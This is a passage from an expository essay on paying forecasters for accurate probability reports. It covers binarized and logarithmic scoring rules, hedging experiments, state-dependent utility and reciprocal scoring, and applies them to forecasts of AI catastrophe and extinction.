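Suppose she believes 5% but reports 15%. The exaggeration matters only if z falls between the two. If z is 12%, she gets a bet that she thinks has a 5% chance of winning, when an honest report would have got her a lottery with a 12% chance. Understating can also hurt her, by giving her a lottery that is worse than the bet. So honesty is best whatever number the computer draws, and her attitude to risk doesn't matter. But z falls between 5% and 15% only one time in ten, and when it does, the exaggeration lowers her chance of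 winning by five percentage points on average. Her overall chance therefore falls by half a point. Under the binarized rule, it would fall by a full point.

### Showing people the incentives

Danz and colleagues tested whether the binarized rule works on real people, using undergraduates in Pittsburgh. A computer picked either a red urn or a blue urn, and participants had to state the probability that it had picked red. The correct answer, such as 2 in 10, was on the screen. Participants did this for ten rounds, with an $8 prize at stake, and went on to harder questions after seeing balls from the urn. All participants heard that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

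Each group had about 60 people, and the groups differed in how much else they knew about the payment. The table gives the percentage of answers that differed from the known chance.

| What participants knew about the payment | Chance of red was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | Chance of red was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for every answer | 53% | 25% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 40% | 22% |
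| Short description of the procedure, without numbers | 28% | 20% |
| Only that honesty gave the best chance | 20% | 24% |

Participants who saw the incentives in full gave more than twice as many false answers to the uneven questions as participants who saw none of the numbers. False answers missed by 17 points on average. In the group with full information, errors towards 50% were more common, with 28% of answers to the uneven questions moving towards the middle and 17% towards the nearer end of the scale. In the group that saw none of the numbers, 6% moved towards the middle and 11% towards the nearer end.

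Another group started without the numbers but saw after each round the chance of winning that their answers had earned. The share of false answers in this group rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two, so confusion about the question probably doesn't explain them.

The most likely explanation is that participants were hedging, since doing so barely reduced their chance of winning. Someone who knows the chance of red is 80% but reports 70% lowers her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, while raising her chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. One participant explained that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn the computer had picked, and mostly gave that answer. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who gave false answers. The calculator removed the tendency to answer too close to 50%, so some participants had probably just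 failed to combine the two chances into an overall chance of winning.

Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the lotteries without mentioning beliefs, and most did not choose the one with the highest overall chance of winning. The ordinary Brier rule did no better; showing people its incentives raised false answers to the uneven questions from 26% to 39%. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reports the same kind of result for probability matching and attributes it to participants misunderstanding the incentives. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

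These experiments had no severe outcomes, and the lowest chance in the main one was 20%, so they provide evidence about payment but not about the severity effect. Two lessons probably carry over to forecasts of severe outcomes. First, leaning towards 50% on an unlikely event means overstating its probability, so a payment scheme meant to restrain cautious forecasters could raise their answers. Second, the scheme can hide real differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of competition in which men are more confident than women that they will win a tournament. When participants did not see the payment numbers, men put their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they saw the numbers, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A gap between answers about severe and mild outcomes could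 shrink in the same way, so an analyst should check that payment has not pulled answers to questions with known probabilities towards 50%.

The practical remedy is to tell forecasters that honest reporting gives them the best chance of winning the prize, and to offer the details to anyone who wants them. Of the 60 participants who received this offer, one asked for the details. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending this, with some justification. If people report honestly only when they can't see the incentives, the instruction probably causes much of the honesty that economists attribute to the money.

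### Money and motivated answers

Participants had no reason to want the urn to be red, but people who forecast disasters often care which answer is right or which answer others hear. Paying them for accuracy could stop them from deliberately misreporting what they believe, or make them look harder at the evidence. It could also change nothing, because they already believe the number they report.

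Experiments on political facts support the first possibility. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans give different answers to questions such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply narrowed these differences. Prior, Sood and Khanna found in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015) that payment reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy, as did a plain on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Many partisans seem to have known or suspected that the answer they liked was wrong, and to have given it to show support for their side.

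In a 2012 study, Simmons and Massey offered American football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions. According to Engelmann and colleagues, the money did not correct the fans' excessive optimism about their own team. The fans apparently believed their predictions. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Lench and Ditto in which incentives had no effect on people's optimism about bad events in their own lives.

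Their own experiments with shocks and losses come closest to testing payment against severity, because they also varied the bonus for accuracy. In their starting model, which resembles the calculation with k above, people trade the comfort of a false belief against the money it costs them, so a bigger bonus should reduce the bias. In the shock experiment, raising the bonus from €1 to €20 reduced wishful thinking by only about 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When a loss of money replaced the shock, wishful thinking was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 points with a bonus of £8. There was also no reduction in a third experiment, which used bonuses of £0.05 and £10.

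Participants took longer to answer when the bonus was high and said they concentrated harder, but in these tasks the extra effort did little to improve accuracy. In the fourth experiment, participants judged whether most of the dots on a screen were red or blue, and they had up to 40 seconds, long enough to count them. Here the higher bonus improved accuracy by about 1.6 points. It also reduced wishful thinking, but only among people who said they sometimes counted the dots. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the comfort of a false belief against the money it could lose them. Money helps when it leads people to better evidence, which leaves less room for the bias.

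All of this evidence concerned a bias towards the comforting answer, the reverse of a severity effect. The studies of fans and partisans did not vary severity, so they are only analogies, but they suggest that payment changes what people report much more than what they believe. The researcher who believes 5% but tells a journalist 15% to prevent complacency resembles the partisans, and payment for a confidential forecast might well lead her to report 5%. A colleague who has come to believe 15% after months of imagining the catastrophe resembles the fans. Payment would help him only if it led him to evidence he had not examined, and no evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe is as decisive as counting dots.

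An experiment could settle much of this by using a matched pair in which severity is known to raise the answers, such as Harris's orchard, and paying half of the participants for accuracy. Varying the size of the prize would be especially useful, because the calculation with k predicts that the gap will shrink steadily as the prize grows, while the results of Engelmann and colleagues suggest that it may not shrink at all.

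### The price of exaggerating a small probability

Even forecasters who respond to money have little reason to be careful about very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance and reports 1%. Under a $100 Brier rule, her expected loss is

100 × (0.01 − 0.0001)² = $0.0098

or about one cent. She has overstated the odds by a factor of about 100, which is 4.6 in log-odds. The same cent would buy someone who believes 50% a move to 51%, which is only 0.04 in log-odds. The lottery-ticket version has the same weakness, because it uses the same squares. To make the hundredfold exaggeration cost $10, the prize would have to be about $100,000.

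The logarithmic rule imposes a larger penalty. To compare the two rules on a common scale, suppose that each pays $100 for a certain and correct answer and $75 for an answer of 50%. The logarithmic payment is then 100 + 36.07·ln r dollars if the event happens, with 1 − r in place of r if it doesn't. Under this rule, a forecaster who reports 1% instead of 0.01% loses 34 cents in expectation. The next table shows what a forecaster would lose under each rule by answering with a severity weight of 10.

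| Believed | Stated | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | $16.74 | $19.96 |
| 5% | 34% | $8.69 | $9.25 |
| 1% | 9.2% | $0.67 | $2.28 |
| 0.1% | 1% | $0.008 | $0.24 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | $0.00008 | $0.02 |

Every row has the same gap in log-odds, but its price falls sharply as the event becomes rarer. When the probability is near zero, making the event ten times rarer cuts the price by a factor of about 100 under the Brier rule and about 10 under the logarithmic rule.

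The calculation with k seemed to show that payment reduces the severity weight equally at every probability. That result depends on the model's assumption that the forecaster's own penalties, like the payment, shrink as the probability nears zero. Real motives may not shrink this way. A researcher may care far more about whether a newspaper prints "1%" or "0.01%" than about a payment of one cent or 34 cents, because printing "1%" could start a public debate and printing "0.01%" would probably end it.

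The logarithmic rule also penalizes understating a small probability more than overstating it. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.01% loses $1.31 in expectation, nearly four times what she would lose if she believed 0.01% and reported 1%. This helps if the main worry is that people will dismiss rare disasters, but it is less useful against a severity effect, where the usual mistake is to overstate the probability of such disasters.

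Its larger penalties are difficult to collect, too. On the scale above, someone who reports 0.01% receives almost $100 if the catastrophe doesn't happen, but owes $232 if it does. An organisation could avoid this by refusing reports below 0.01% and shrinking the scale until the lowest possible payment is zero, but then the hundredfold exaggeration costs the forecaster only 10 cents. If it keeps the larger scale, nearly all of the incentive to take a small probability seriously comes from money the forecaster would owe after the catastrophe.

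## When the event would harm the forecaster

The proof that a scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. That is reasonable if she is forecasting a flood that would harm only strangers, but less so if the flood would harm her. She may badly need $100 for a motel if the flood destroys her house, but the money is worth nothing to her if she drowns. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of a reward to a person depends on whether the event happens.

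*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) mainly argues that an expert's stated probability can depend both on the payment for her forecast and on what else she stands to gain or lose from the event. An expert meets the article's no-stakes condition if, apart from that payment, she would gain or lose nothing from the event.

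### The value of a dollar after the event

Suppose a forecaster has no wish to influence anybody and cares only about her own money. An extra dollar is worth a to her if there is a flood and b if there isn't. If the payment is small compared with her wealth, the expected value to her of reporting r under the $100 Brier rule is

p·a·[100 − 100(1 − r)²] + (1 − p)·b·[100 − 100r²]

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives p·a·(1 − r) = (1 − p)·b·r. Let w be a/b, the value of an extra dollar after a flood divided by its value without one. Then

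r = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

This is the same formula that described a cautious forecaster, and w is still how many times worse it is for her to understate the probability than to overstate it. Understating costs her money after a flood, when she needs it most.

For example, suppose the value she puts on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her savings, and a flood would destroy nine tenths of them. Then w is 10. If she believes the chance of a flood is 1%, her best report is about 9%. She is using the forecast as insurance. Compared with an honest report, it earns her 83 cents less if there is no flood and $15.50 more if there is one. Her report differs from her belief by 2.3 in log-odds, although she is neither frightened nor trying to warn anyone.

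Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that under every proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic rule, a risk-averse person reports a lower probability the more money she would gain from the event. They also prove that losses from the event raise the probability she reports.

The prospect of extinction instead lowers the forecaster's best report to 0%, whether she believes the probability is 0.01% or 90%. Any higher report costs her money if humanity survives, and the extra payment it would earn after extinction is worth nothing to her, so w is 0.

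Many disasters lie between these cases. If the forecaster doesn't care what happens to her money after her death, w is her chance of surviving the event multiplied by the value of a dollar to her if she survives. The table shows her best report for five events, each of which she considers 1% likely. The chances of survival and the values of a dollar are invented.

| Event | Chance she survives | Value of a dollar if she does | w | Best report |
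|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood on another continent | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Financial crash that takes most of her savings | 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.2% |
| Pandemic that kills 10% of humanity | 90% | 10 | 9 | 8.3% |
| War that kills 99% of humanity | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Human extinction | 0% | – | 0 | 0% |

A reader of the forecaster's reports would conclude that she thinks the pandemic is about 80 times as likely as the war. If she answered one question about an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and another about extinction from AI, payment could raise her first answer and lower her second.

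A disaster can lower w without killing the forecaster. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease. She believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Tsakas supposes that a dollar would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they could spend it together. Under a quadratic rule, she therefore reports a 90% chance of recovery, which puts the chance that he stays paralysed at 10% when she believes it is 90%. If his employer would renew his contract only for a recovery chance above 80%, her report would lead the employer to renew it by mistake.

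Payment can raise or lower the probability a forecaster reports for a harmful event. Losing savings tends to make a dollar more valuable, while losing one's health or family can make it less valuable. An analyst would have to know a lot about each forecaster's life to correct for this. Such knowledge wouldn't help with extinction, because everyone with a w of 0 gives the same answer.

State-dependent utility also changes the earlier result for a forecaster who cares about both money and the consequences of her answer. With a cautious weight of 10 and a payment of relative size k, her overall weight was (10 + k)/(1 + k), which falls towards 1 as the payment grows. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her after the event, her weight becomes (10 + 3k)/(1 + k), which never falls below 3. If the event is extinction, money is worth nothing to her afterwards, and her weight becomes 10/(1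 + k). At k = 9 she would then report exactly what she believes, but only because her caution happens to offset the effect of money becoming worthless. At k = 20 she would report 2.4% when she believes 5%. An organisation that raised its prizes could therefore push her report below her true belief without noticing.

### Why lottery tickets don't help

Lottery tickets deal with risk aversion, but the prize may still be worth more to the forecaster if the event happens than if it doesn't. Suppose she has $10,000 now and would have $1,000 after a flood, and her welfare is the natural logarithm of her wealth. Winning $100 adds ln(1.01), or about 0.01, to her welfare if there is no flood, and ln(1.1), or about 0.095, if there is. The prize is therefore worth about 9.6 times as much to her after a flood. Under the same formula as before, with w equal to 9.6, she reports 8.8% if she believes the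 probability of a flood is 1%.

Probability matching leads to the same result. If the prize is worth 1 to her without a flood and w with one, the bet on the flood is worth wp. A lottery that pays the prize with probability z is worth z·(wp + 1 − p), because she could win it whether or not there is a flood. The two are equal when z is wp/(wp + 1 − p), so she reports that number instead of p.

Kadane and colleagues compare lotteries and scoring rules with promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens. When the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries recover her belief even if she is averse to risk, while the other two methods do so only as the payments shrink towards zero. When she has another stake and is averse to risk, all three can give the wrong probability. They work if she values every dollar equally, both at any level of wealth and whether or not the event happens.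 The second condition rules out the woman in Tsakas's example.

### Forecasters who make the same bets

A better payment rule can't solve the problem either. Suppose Ann believes there is a 1% chance of a flood, and a dollar would be worth ten times as much to her afterwards. Bea believes the chance is 9.2%, and a dollar would be worth the same to her either way. Someone offers them both a bet that wins $20 if there is a flood and loses $1 if there isn't. For Ann, the possible win is worth 0.01 × 10 × 20, or 2, and the possible loss is worth 0.99. For Bea, they are worth about 1.84 and 0.91. The possible win is worth about twice as much as the possible loss to each of them, so they both accept.

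Ann and Bea will agree about every other small bet on the flood too, because only the product of probability and value affects their choices. Under any payment scheme, making a report means choosing from a list of bets. Ann and Bea will therefore make the same report, and at least one of them is not stating her belief. Tsakas gives a general version of this argument, in which an analyst can start with any belief that gives every outcome some chance, then explain the same choices with a different belief by rescaling the values of money.

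The usual solution is to assume that money has the same value whether or not the event happens. But the probability inferred from a forecaster's bets can then depend on the form of payment. Suppose she believes there is a 1% chance of a flood that would leave the value of a dollar unchanged but make a bottle of clean water 20 times as valuable to her. Her bets would imply a probability of 1% if they were paid in dollars and about 17% if they were paid in bottles. An analyst who saw only the bets would have no reason to trust one figure over the other.

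*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* also discusses theorists who don't see this as a problem, because either description predicts the same choices. That is a fair reply if the analyst only wants to know how somebody will bet. But people who ask for a forecast usually want to use it in their own decisions, where it matters whether Ann believes 1% or 9.2%. Leonard Savage, who helped found subjective expected utility theory, wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

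Karni and Safra proved a related result in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996). As Armantier and Treich describe it, an experimenter who can't observe a person's stakes can't get an unbiased probability from the rates at which that person trades one reward for another. This holds even if the experimenter knows how the person values money and can run several experiments on them.

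This also affects how organisations should test payment. In the matched pair about hospital ventilators, a dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens, so payment might shrink the gap between the severe and mild answers. The same payment could still distort forecasts of a disaster that would ruin or kill her. A more demanding test would give participants money that they would lose if the event happened.

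### Stakes and hedging in the laboratory

Armantier and Treich ran an experiment close to this in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, with 301 current and former university students. The participants considered 30 events based on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event they chose one of 149 pairs of payments, calculated from a quadratic rule with a top payment of about 4,000 CFA francs, or $9. The instructions didn't mention probabilities, but each choice corresponded to one.

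Some groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. As the theory predicts, they reported lower probabilities than people without a bonus, and the larger bonus had the larger effect. Reporting a lower probability didn't change the bonus, but it reduced the payment for accuracy if the event happened, when they would also have the bonus, and raised it if the event didn't happen. However, the effect was weaker than the theory predicted for risk-averse people. The larger bonus should have pushed every report below the true probability, but some reports weren't below it.

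The differences were clear mainly for events with probabilities above 25%. At the lowest probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes, the groups gave similar answers, but this doesn't show that stakes have no effect there. Halving the odds of a 5% event lowers its probability by less than three percentage points, and such a change is easy to miss with as few as 41 people in a group. The experiment also used only gains, so it didn't test the same theory's prediction that participants who lose money when the event happens will report higher probabilities.

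Other groups received 2,000 francs that they could bet on the event. A winning bet paid either double or quadruple the amount staked. In theory, this can destroy all the information in a forecast. Suppose each dollar staked brings a profit of $3 if the event happens. A person who can choose how much to bet keeps adding to the stake until one more dollar would make no difference to her. At that point

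3·p·a = (1 − p)·b

so w times her odds is 1/3. That product is also the odds she reports, so she reports 25%, whatever she believes. If she believes in the event more strongly, she bets more on it and leaves her forecast unchanged. This holds as long as she bets some of her money but not all of it.

The students partly behaved as the theory predicted. They bet more on likely events, and they reported lower probabilities for those events than people who couldn't bet. Their reports also changed less with the true probability than those of people who couldn't bet, but were far from constant. With quadruple returns, people overstated the probability of events less likely than about 40% and understated the probability of more likely ones. The predicted dividing line was 25%.

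Economists call it hedging when people use one decision to protect themselves against the results of another. In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) studied hedging by paying participants for both their decisions and their predictions. They concluded that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity for it is very prominent. When the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong, many participants hedged, and some of those who didn't hedge changed their behaviour because they expected others to do so. The abstract of a 2008 version was more reassuring, saying that the results instilled confidence in existing methods.

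These experiments suggest that people respond to their stakes, but less than a perfectly calculating forecaster would. Someone who believes 1% would therefore probably report less than 9%, and someone forecasting extinction may report more than 0%, since few people would calculate coldly enough to ignore the event altogether. However, the bonuses were worth less than $20, and a forecaster's stake in a real catastrophe is much larger.

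Blanco and colleagues remove the opportunity to hedge by choosing at random whether to pay each participant for the decision or for the prediction. Because participants never receive both payments, they can't use one to insure against a loss on the other. This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls both payments, but an organisation can't randomise whether an event such as a flood will affect the forecaster.

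### Changing the forecasters or the payment

The simplest remedy is to choose forecasters who have no stake in the event. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that the curvature of a person's utility for money is unimportant when payments are small enough, an assumption he called the hypothesis of rigidity. *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* (Kadane and Winkler, 1987) shows that the expert's fortune, apart from the payment, must also be independent of the event.

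Small payments can't substitute for using forecasters whom the event wouldn't harm. In the lottery example, cutting the prize from $100 to $1 makes the distortion slightly worse, because the prize's value after a flood rises from 9.6 to almost exactly 10 times its value without one. An organisation could hire hydrologists in Norway to forecast a flood in Peru, but it would have nobody comparable to hire for an AI catastrophe that affects everybody.

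Very large payments can help with some kinds of stakes, but no prize helps if the event would kill the forecaster. If the prize in the same example were $1 million, it would make the forecaster rich with or without a flood. It would be worth only 1.5 times as much to her after a flood, and her report would fall to 1.5%. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, and Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, offer procedures that assume there is a limit to how much any sum of money can be worth to a person. As Tsakas points out, these procedures approach the true belief only as the payments grow without bound, so they require either an enormous budget or hypothetical payments. Jaffray and Karni also propose a procedure that first infers the person's other stakes from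 her choices, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't work for someone who cares about the event for reasons other than money.

### Paying for an interest in the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a forecaster who cares what somebody will do with his forecast. In the paper's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and might get a kickback. Suppose the kickback is $200, the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%, and the forecaster believes it is 30%. Under a $100 Brier rule, reporting 40% instead of 30% costs him $1 on average and earns him $200.

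Boutilier's solution is to pay the ordinary score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor rents the hall, she deducts $200 from his payment. The deduction cancels the kickback, leaving only the score, so honesty is again his best choice. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as he can check afterwards what she did.

The mayor does have to know the size of the kickback. If it is really $204, the forecaster still gains $4 from a false report that changes her decision, so he would be willing to move his answer by up to 20 percentage points. Boutilier derives limits of this kind on how far a forecaster will move his report from his honest probability. He also notes that small false reports do limited damage, because they can change the decision only when the honest probability is near the mayor's threshold, where she hardly cares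 which option she takes.

This approach directly addresses the caution that the severity weight originally described, but it seems practical only when the stakes are modest. A researcher who thinks her answer could affect humanity's chances of survival might value the right decision at more than any organisation could deduct. The rule also adds her payment to her other interests as if a dollar always had the same value, so it does not solve the problem of Ann and Bea.

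### Asking for less, or asking indirectly

Another proposal tries to recover only the information a forecaster adds to what everyone already knew, rather than the forecaster's beliefs. People play an insurance game before they learn anything relevant. Once they have adjusted their holdings, they respond to lottery-ticket payments as if they had no stake in the event and had all started from the same known probability.

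Suppose people can bet freely on a flood at the odds implied by a public figure of 2%. Each person bets until w times her own odds equals 2 to 98, whatever her belief and stakes. One forecaster then privately learns something that doubles her odds. If she can't change her bets, she will report odds of 4 to 98, or a probability of 3.9%. That report combines the public figure with her new evidence and doesn't depend on her personal stakes.

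For many purposes, this is all a decision maker needs. But forecasters have to be insured before they see the evidence, and AI specialists formed their views long ago. If forecasters disagree because they started from different assumptions, the method replaces those assumptions with a single one. It also relies on people playing the game as theory predicts, which seems optimistic after the results from Ouagadougou. Insurance also can't help when the event is extinction, because money would no longer be of value to the forecaster.

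Tsakas has a more direct method, which still aims to recover p. Suppose the woman with the paralysed husband hears that a doctor has predicted his recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing. If the doctor is a charlatan, she should still believe that the chance of recovery is 10%. If she would believe it is 30% when the doctor is a real expert, her overall probability of recovery is 20%.

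The analyst doesn't ask about the recovery. Instead, the analyst pays her for answers to two other questions: how likely is it that the doctor is a charlatan if her husband recovers, and how likely is it if he doesn't? Her honest answers are 25% and 56.25%. Each payment depends on the doctor's status within a single case, so it doesn't matter that money is worth 81 times as much to her in one case as in the other. Let R be her overall probability of recovery. The two answers must average to the known 50%, so

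0.25·R + 0.5625·(1 − R) = 0.5

which gives R = 20%. The chance that he recovers and the doctor is a charlatan is 0.25 × 20%, or 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of a charlatan gives 10%, which is her original belief.

The method assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly, although Tsakas describes a way to adjust for people who don't. It also assumes that she has no interest in the doctor's honesty once she knows what has happened to her husband. Both assumptions are easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

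Small probabilities are harder to recover. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has a 1% chance, and would believe 3% if a warning came from a real expert. Her honest answers are 25% if the disaster happens and about 50.5% if it doesn't. Rounding the second answer to 50% gives a calculated belief of 0%, and rounding it to 51% gives 1.9%. A half-point error, which would hardly matter in an ordinary forecast, can erase the estimated risk or nearly double it. The method fails completely for extinction, because she has no reason to care about a payment for her answer about a world without people.

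Armantier and Treich suggest considering not paying forecasters for accuracy. In one of their treatments, students chose among imaginary payments and received a flat fee. Their answers were noisier than those of students whose pay depended on their choices, but on average closer to the true probabilities. Another group could earn ten times the usual amount, up to slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary, and gave answers further from the truth. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. However, the students had no reason to exaggerate the chance of a dice roll, and a flat fee does nothing to offset a frightened or cautious forecaster's reasons to exaggerate the chance of a catastrophe.

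## Rewarding forecasts that cannot be checked

No organisation can effectively reward forecasters for being right about human extinction by 2100. A prize is worthless after extinction, and if humanity survives, it would be paid in 2101, when most of today's forecasters will be dead. Even forecasters who care about their heirs have little to gain, because at 5% interest, $100 in 2101 is worth about $2.60 today.

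One alternative is to reward forecasters for matching other people's forecasts, which the organisation can observe now. Another is to make bets in which some of the money changes hands before the event.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' forecasts instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which an organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone submits a forecast, and the organiser finds each team's median. A forecaster's prize shrinks with the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median, so the organiser can pay her within days.

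The method relies on a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a less accurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The forecasters win only if they all give the same number. They could say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Karger and colleagues' solution is to include one forecaster who always does the serious work. If the other two know this, and expect serious work to lead everyone to the same number, they do best by working too.

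In the formal version, T is a forecaster's best estimate of the truth and M is the average she expects from the others. She cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best forecast is

(α·T + π·M) / (α + π)

If everyone's evidence is unbiased, she has no reason to expect the others' estimates to be higher or lower than her own. M then equals T, so she reports T. The prize gives her a reason to look for better evidence, but no reason to report anything other than what that evidence supports. But this argument holds only if errors centre on the truth, and a shared severity effect would shift them all in the same direction.

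### Two tests

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and Covid deaths in India. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to predict the real outcomes, and another by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the prizes only by lottery. In the table, zero is the control group's average error, and lower numbers are better.

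| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, whole range of estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Paid on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Rewarding people for matching superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as paying them based on outcomes when the measure was their best guesses, and slightly worse when it also included their high and low estimates. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people. However, the superforecasters being predicted had a reason to be right because they were competing on real outcomes, whereas neither team forecasting extinction would have that reason.

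The experiment didn't vary severity. Neither payment brought the public's forecasts of daily Covid deaths in India close to those of superforecasters. The median forecast was 2,667 in the control group, 2,464 among those paid for matching and 2,406 among those paid on outcomes, compared with 1,565 among superforecasters. Fear need not explain the difference, since India's daily deaths had been much higher a few weeks earlier.

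In the second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 possible policies, such as a national mask mandate. The forecasters worked alone for four days before they could see their teammates' forecasts. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

The teams agreed with one another but shared an error, which in this case led them to underestimate total deaths. In August 2020 they expected about 280,000 deaths that year, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 their median forecast was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

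### What reciprocal scoring does to severity

Because the prize arrives within days, a dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not humanity later dies out, so state-dependent utility is no longer a problem. Reciprocal scoring may also weaken the wish to warn people. A researcher who would tell a journalist that the risk is 15% to prevent complacency has less reason to exaggerate when predicting what another team will say.

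The organiser can also make it expensive to exaggerate a small probability by measuring distance in log-odds instead of percentage points. Suppose she pays $100 minus $4 times the squared distance in log-odds between a forecaster's answer and the other team's median. A forecaster who states 1% when that median is 0.01% then loses about $85. Under the $100 Brier rule, someone who believed 0.01% and stated 1% lost about one cent.

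None of this helps if most of the other team inflates its answers. Suppose two teams of five answer a matched pair, and all ten members believe each outcome has a 1% chance. Everyone answers 1% to the mild question. On the severe question, without a prize, cautious members with a severity weight of 10 would answer 9.2%, and the others would still answer 1%. If each team has two cautious members, both medians are 1%, and the prize encourages the cautious members to lower their answers. With three cautious members on each team, both medians are 9.2%, and the prize encourages the other two to raise theirs.

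The gap between the severe and mild medians is zero with two cautious members per team and 2.3 in log-odds with three. The prize only makes individuals agree with the majority, so both gaps would be the same without it.

A bigger prize doesn't solve this. Let c be the answer a cautious forecaster would give without payment, m the median she expects from the other team, and k the weight of the prize relative to her own reasons for caution. With squared penalties, her best answer is

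r = (c + k·m) / (1 + k)

If everyone is equally cautious, they all give the same answer, so m equals r and the equation reduces to r = c. With c at 9.2%, everyone reports 9.2% whether the prize is $1 or $1 million. If payment depended on outcomes instead, a larger prize would at least reduce the severity weight, provided the event didn't change the value of money.

Forecasters can have reason to misreport their beliefs even if they aren't cautious. If everyone believes 1% but expects the other team to say 9.2%, they will all say 9.2% and win the full prize. A milder version of this seems to have happened in the Covid policy study. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, and they estimated the average difference at 15%. Four said they had thought the other group might be biased in a certain direction.

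Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records tend to be well calibrated, so a forecaster who assumes they are biased will usually lose money. This is a good defence for questions like the ones these people were scored on. It is less convincing for extinction, because nobody has shown that their extinction forecasts are free of a severity effect. Asking a matched pair of questions under reciprocal scoring would test this, but neither study did so.

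Reciprocal scoring can also lower a forecast by giving a specialist an incentive to leave out evidence that the other team lacks. Its designers recommend large teams with free discussion. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the evidence independently, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%. Large teams help when the evidence is an obscure article, but they help less when it is a judgment that took years of technical work to form. If AI specialists gave lower answers because they expected others not to share their reasons, an analyst could wrongly conclude that severity was having less effect on their judged probabilities.

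### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to apply these ideas to extinction. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, mentions bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' predictions.

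In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues use the term "shadowing" for pairing each long-range question with a second question about how others will answer it. The organiser can score the second answer almost immediately. A bonus for that answer gives people a reason to understand each other, but it does not directly penalise them for inflating their own forecasts.

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

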